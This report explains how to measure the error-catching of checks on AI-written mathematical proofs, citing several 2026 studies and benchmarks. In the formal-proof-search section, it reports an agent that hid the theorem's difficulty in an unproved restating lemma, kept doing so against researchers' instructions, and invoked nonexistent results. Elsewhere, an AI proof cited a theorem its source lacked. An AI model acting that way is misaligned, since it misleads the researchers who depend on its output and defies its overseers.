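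The amount of human work also depends on how often the agent is right to begin with. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for it. Let p be the share of the agent's answers that are correct, c the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects, and f the share of correct answers that it rejects by mistake. For each correct answer that gets through, the number of answers a person has to review is

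1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f)).

Suppose c is 85% and f is 5%. On hard problems, where only 5% of answers are correct, the formula gives 4 reviews per correct answer, compared with 20 without a checker, but three of every four answers that pass are still wrong. On easier problems, where half the answers are correct, only about one in seven that pass is wrong. A workflow that is reliable on textbook exercises can therefore produce mostly wrong results on open problems, even if its checks work equally well on both.

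### Planting known errors

A test with planted errors provides the missing denominator, because the people who run it know how many errors there are. For derivations like those in the Boscia project, it could work as follows:

1. Collect 80 derivations that experts have checked, and plant one error in each of 40.
2. Find a counterexample for each planted error, to confirm that the claim is now false.
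3. Give all 80 to agents in random order, without telling them which contain errors.
4. Run the whole set with no checks, with each check alone and with all of them, starting fresh sessions each time.
5. Record which check raised each alarm, whether it did so before the experiments began, and how much computing and review time the run took.

The counterexamples matter because some changes that look like errors are harmless. For example, replacing γ with 2γ in the budget for dual tightening weakens the rule but keeps it true wherever it was true before, since γ is never negative. A check that accepts this change has not missed a false claim.

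Suppose the full set of checks catches 34 of the 40 errors, a catch rate of 85%. Another 40 errors of the same kinds would probably give a slightly different number. For n errors and an observed rate r, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval with the limits

(r + z²/2n ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

Here the interval runs from about 71% to 93%, so the checks might be missing anywhere from one error in 14 to more than one in four. If they had caught 340 of 400 errors, the interval would narrow to between 81% and 88%.

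The comparison between runs shows what each check adds. The figures in this table are invented:

| Checks | Errors caught before experiments | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Symbolic only | 18 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Numerical only | 31 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Both | 34 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The agent catches 34 errors with both checks and four with neither, so the two checks together add 30 catches. The symbolic check adds 14 catches when used alone, but only three when added to the numerical check.

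A difference of three errors could be luck, because an agent doesn't work exactly the same way in every session. Every run covers the same 40 errors, so one can compare the runs error by error. Suppose the agent with both checks caught four errors that it missed with the numerical check alone, and missed one that it had caught. If the symbolic check made no difference, a split at least as uneven as four to one would still occur 37.5% of the time. Although 40 errors are enough to show that checking helps, they are too few to settle whether the symbolic check is worth keeping.

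The results should also be broken down by type of error. An overall rate of 85% could mean that the checks caught all 34 algebra errors and none of the six missing conditions. The Boscia enumeration script might well produce this pattern, since it tested only full cubes, where the missing condition always holds.

The test should continue into the experiments, even for errors that no check catches. Checking first saves little if the benchmarks expose most errors within minutes, but it saves a lot if errors survive into the final report or use up days of computing before anyone notices. The case for a verification-first workflow depends on how soon the experiments expose errors, which the Berlin case studies do not measure.

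### Why planted errors differ from natural ones

People who plant errors often choose ones that are easy to make and label, such as a flipped sign. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of errors in mathematics papers, warns that inserted errors can be esoteric or unnatural.

A set of 40 flipped signs would not test whether a workflow catches the other kinds of errors that agents often make in research proofs. In a later round of First Proof, referees found that AI proofs tended to cover the routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest step. One proof cited a paper for a theorem that matched the problem almost exactly, but the paper did not contain that theorem.

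A test with planted errors may also give too high a catch rate because the errors don't come from the agent's own misunderstanding. When an agent misunderstands something, it can make the same mistake in its formula and its test script, so the test may miss it. The agent may write a correct script for a formula with a planted error, and so get credit for catching an error it would have missed in its own work.

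A better way to imitate a natural error is to change something the agent reads before it starts. For example, the project notes could define the Frank–Wolfe gap with the wrong sign. The agent would then derive the wrong budget itself, and could write a test that it passes. Unlike an error planted in the finished formula, this measures whether the workflow checks its sources.

Test designers have tried other ways to make planted errors more realistic. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) includes mistakes that language models commonly make in formal proofs, such as applying a lemma to the wrong objects, and adds comments that defend the faulty reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) combines computer-generated proofs, some with random errors inserted, with language-model proofs that contain natural errors. Half of the proofs are correct,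 so the set can also measure false alarms. Reporting catch rates separately for planted and natural errors would show how well the planted ones substitute for the natural ones.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Nobody knows how many errors a real project contains, but you can estimate the number by having two reviewers work separately and comparing how many of the same errors they find. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark some, release them and count how many marked fish are in the next catch.

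Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a catch rate of two thirds. If the 10 errors on the second list are two thirds of the total, the total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors out of an estimated 15, which leaves an estimated one undetected. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If only 6 errors had been on both lists, the estimated total would have been 20, with four still undetected.

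The method assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose the derivation contains six more errors that all depend on a condition neither reviewer thinks to question. The two lists stay the same and the estimate is still 15, but the true total is 21 and seven errors remain unfound. Obvious errors also make the estimate too low, because they increase the overlap without showing how well the reviewers find difficult ones.

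The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on the first half of a proof and the other on the second, their lists will hardly overlap, even if together they find every error. Before comparing the lists, someone has to remove the false alarms from both and recognise when two differently worded objections describe the same error.

Two sessions with the same model are a poor pair of reviewers because they can share blind spots. A person and a model, or a model and a numerical test written by someone else, would give a more believable estimate, although they can share blind spots too. The estimate is best read as a minimum, unless the reviewers divided up the work.

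### Catch rates for errors in research proofs

Researchers can also test checkers on known natural errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a theorem, lemma or proposition. The papers contained 109 known errors. The team compared a model that read the whole paper with a method that rewrites each proof as short modules, which a language model then checks one at a time. Each module states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them.

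Even after eight runs with the small model GPT-5.4 mini, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some of these objections may have pointed to real mistakes that the authors had never noticed or mentioned, so their number is only an upper limit on false alarms.

A smaller test used 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof, in which referees had described 24 errors. With a single run of the stronger model GPT-5.5, the modular method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were right. Reading the whole proof at once found 54%, with almost the same precision. The 16 proofs are too few to establish the size of this difference. If the errors are independent, the 95% intervals for the two catch rates are about 47–82% and 35–72%. The test also left out proofs the referees disagreed on, which might be harder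 for a model to judge.

Repeating the review of the whole proof barely raised its catch rate, so the runs must have found mostly the same errors and shared blind spots. If two runs each found the same 13 of the 24 errors, the overlap method would give an estimated total of 13 × 13 / 13 = 13, implying that no errors were left to find, although 11 known errors remained.

Nie and colleagues measured how much work a checker could save human reviewers. Their program, OSVerify, repeatedly splits a proof into smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each. It then judges each possible error separately as unreal, minor or serious, and rejects the proof if any is serious. The researchers used fairly weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve.

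On research-level proofs, with at most 5% of correct proofs rejected, the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 36% of wrong proofs by voting on whole solutions, 58% with OSVerify, and 62% with OSVerify and extra training for the part that judges errors. If one proof in ten is correct and exactly 5% of correct proofs are rejected, the formula above implies that OSVerify without extra training would reduce reviews per correct proof from about seven to five. Averaged over three benchmarks, it reduced the wrong solutions left for people to review by 46%.

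However, Nie and colleagues chose the cut-off for rejecting a proof using the same labeled proofs on which they reported results. On new problems, that cut-off might reject more than 5% of correct proofs. They also report that the program found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it checked. This is some evidence of how common mistakes are in those papers, but it doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes the papers contain.

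### Aletheia on 700 open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 that the site then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia has one component that writes a solution, one that checks it and one that revises it. It returns an answer only if the solution passes the check.

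Aletheia returned 212 answers. Mathematicians could not classify 12 of them, for instance because the question itself was open-ended. They graded the other 200:

| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a misreading of the question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

This study measures how often approved answers are wrong, which is what a researcher who receives one most needs to know. The share of flawed answers that the checker catches is unknown, because nobody graded drafts for the 488 problems without a returned answer. That share is at most 78%. This ceiling assumes that Aletheia produced a flawed answer to each of those 488 problems and held it back, which would mean it stopped 488 of 625 flawed answers. If it produced no answer to some of them, the share would be lower.

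Most of the technically correct solutions, 50 in all, answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often one with a trivial answer. Checking the proofs line by line would not have revealed the misreading.

Four of the 13 useful answers were new mathematics, and two of those solved only part of a problem. Of the other nine, five pointed to solutions that people had already published, and four repeated known results that Aletheia had apparently found independently. In February the team had counted five answers as new. Feng and colleagues warn that the current count may fall further as people find more earlier solutions.

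The mathematicians had to grade about 15 answers for each one that was correct in the intended sense, and 50 for each new one. The first screening took until 21 December, almost two weeks after the run ended. Most of the screeners were not experts in the relevant field, and specialists then checked the promising answers. The dates give some idea of the burden, but we would need the number of hours worked to calculate the review time per result.

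Feng and colleagues also gave the 13 problems Aletheia had solved to Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system with the same base model but without Aletheia's components. Deep Think solved 8 of them using about twice as much computing. This suggests that Aletheia's structure helps, but the comparison favors Aletheia because it leaves out any problems that only Deep Think might have solved. A fairer test would have run both systems on a random sample of the 700 problems.

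The campaign used a model from November 2025, and the team had a substantially stronger one two months later. The percentages apply only to that system, so anyone who changes the model has to measure them again.

### Formal proof search

With a proof assistant, people no longer have to look for gaps in the argument. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems, and it proved or disproved nine (2.5%). It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A language model had translated these conjectures into Lean, so the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the right sequence.

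These success rates measure how often the agent finishes a proof, not how often verification catches an error. The errors that Lean can still miss are mainly in the formal statements. For two Erdős problems, the agent solved a version based on the wrong notion of "density", then solved the corrected version after people fixed the statements. The 44 OEIS results include only statements that a manual review found to be faithful and previously unproved. Calculating how often the translation went wrong would also require the number of statements that the review rejected.

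The rate of nine solved out of 353 counts statements, not problems. The 353 statements include variants and parts of the same problem, as Adamczewski and Bloom explain. The nine solved statements belong to seven problems, only four of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider unambiguously resolved.

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If every attempt cost $300, including the failures, the nine results would have cost about $106,000 in total, or nearly $12,000 each. The real figure depends on how much the agent spent on failed attempts. But as long as most attempts fail, the cost per accepted result will be much higher than the cost per attempt.

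The team also compared this agent with simpler versions, but only on the nine Erdős statements it had solved. The simplest version, which only alternates between writing a proof and reading Lean's error messages, also solved all nine, but at a higher cost on the hardest ones. As with Aletheia, the comparison could not show whether a simpler version can solve problems that the full agent cannot.

The formal check was necessary because readers of an ordinary written proof could have missed the faults in the agent's failed attempts. The agent often put the whole difficulty of the proof into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and it kept doing so after the researchers told it not to. In other attempts it relied on "known" results that did not exist.

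*FrontierMath Erdős* was designed to avoid the gaps in such evidence. Bloom chose the problems in advance for their difficulty and interest, which gave 68 formal statements. Five models each got one attempt per statement, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none. Astra's 68 attempts cost at most $20,400, or $10,200 per solved statement. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that the scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean.

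### First Proof's graded results

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which First Proof ran the systems itself. Four systems had 24 hours to solve ten new research problems without human help. Thirty expert mathematicians then refereed the 39 submissions, with two or three reading each one, without knowing which system had written which proof.

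A submission passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction. By this standard, 17 of the 39 submissions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Together with the published costs, these verdicts give a cost per accepted result:

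| System | Passed | Total cost | Cost per accepted proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil and the UCLA system are both built mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so the table partly shows what they add to the plain model. ProofCouncil solved two problems that the plain model did not, one of them with a new argument that impressed the referees. It also failed to solve one problem that the plain model solved, because of errors in OpenAI's service. The UCLA system passed on the same five problems as the plain model, at about 40 times the cost. Technical faults also affected the Princeton system, so its score may not reflect what it can do.

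Grading the proofs took more human work than the table suggests. At two or three reports per submission, the referees wrote between 78 and 117 reports, or roughly five to seven per accepted proof. If all 30 referees spent both days of the grading meeting on this work, together they spent about three and a half working days per accepted proof. The $23 cost of producing an accepted proof with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is very little compared with the cost of that time.

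The three academic systems tried to check their citations, but referees still found missing or incorrect references in 15 of their 29 submissions. The share of bad references that these checks caught is unknown, because the referee reports do not show how many were removed beforehand. A pass also does not mean that a proof was free of faults, since several passed despite what referees considered serious failures to credit earlier work.

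One rejected proof shows why the referees' expertise matters. On a problem about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a supposedly complete proof that misquoted a known result. The result holds for almost all starting points, but the proof needed it to hold for all of them. The editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error.

First Proof released its third batch in October. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. The problems were new, so the increase since June does not come only from better systems. This time each problem was scored from −1 to 1, with 0 for no submission, so a system could score higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a bad proof. Siege, a set of instructions for Claude Opus 5.5, declined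 five problems and solved three of the other five. It solved 30% of all the problems, but 60% of its answers were correct, which is the more useful figure for someone who has to read them.
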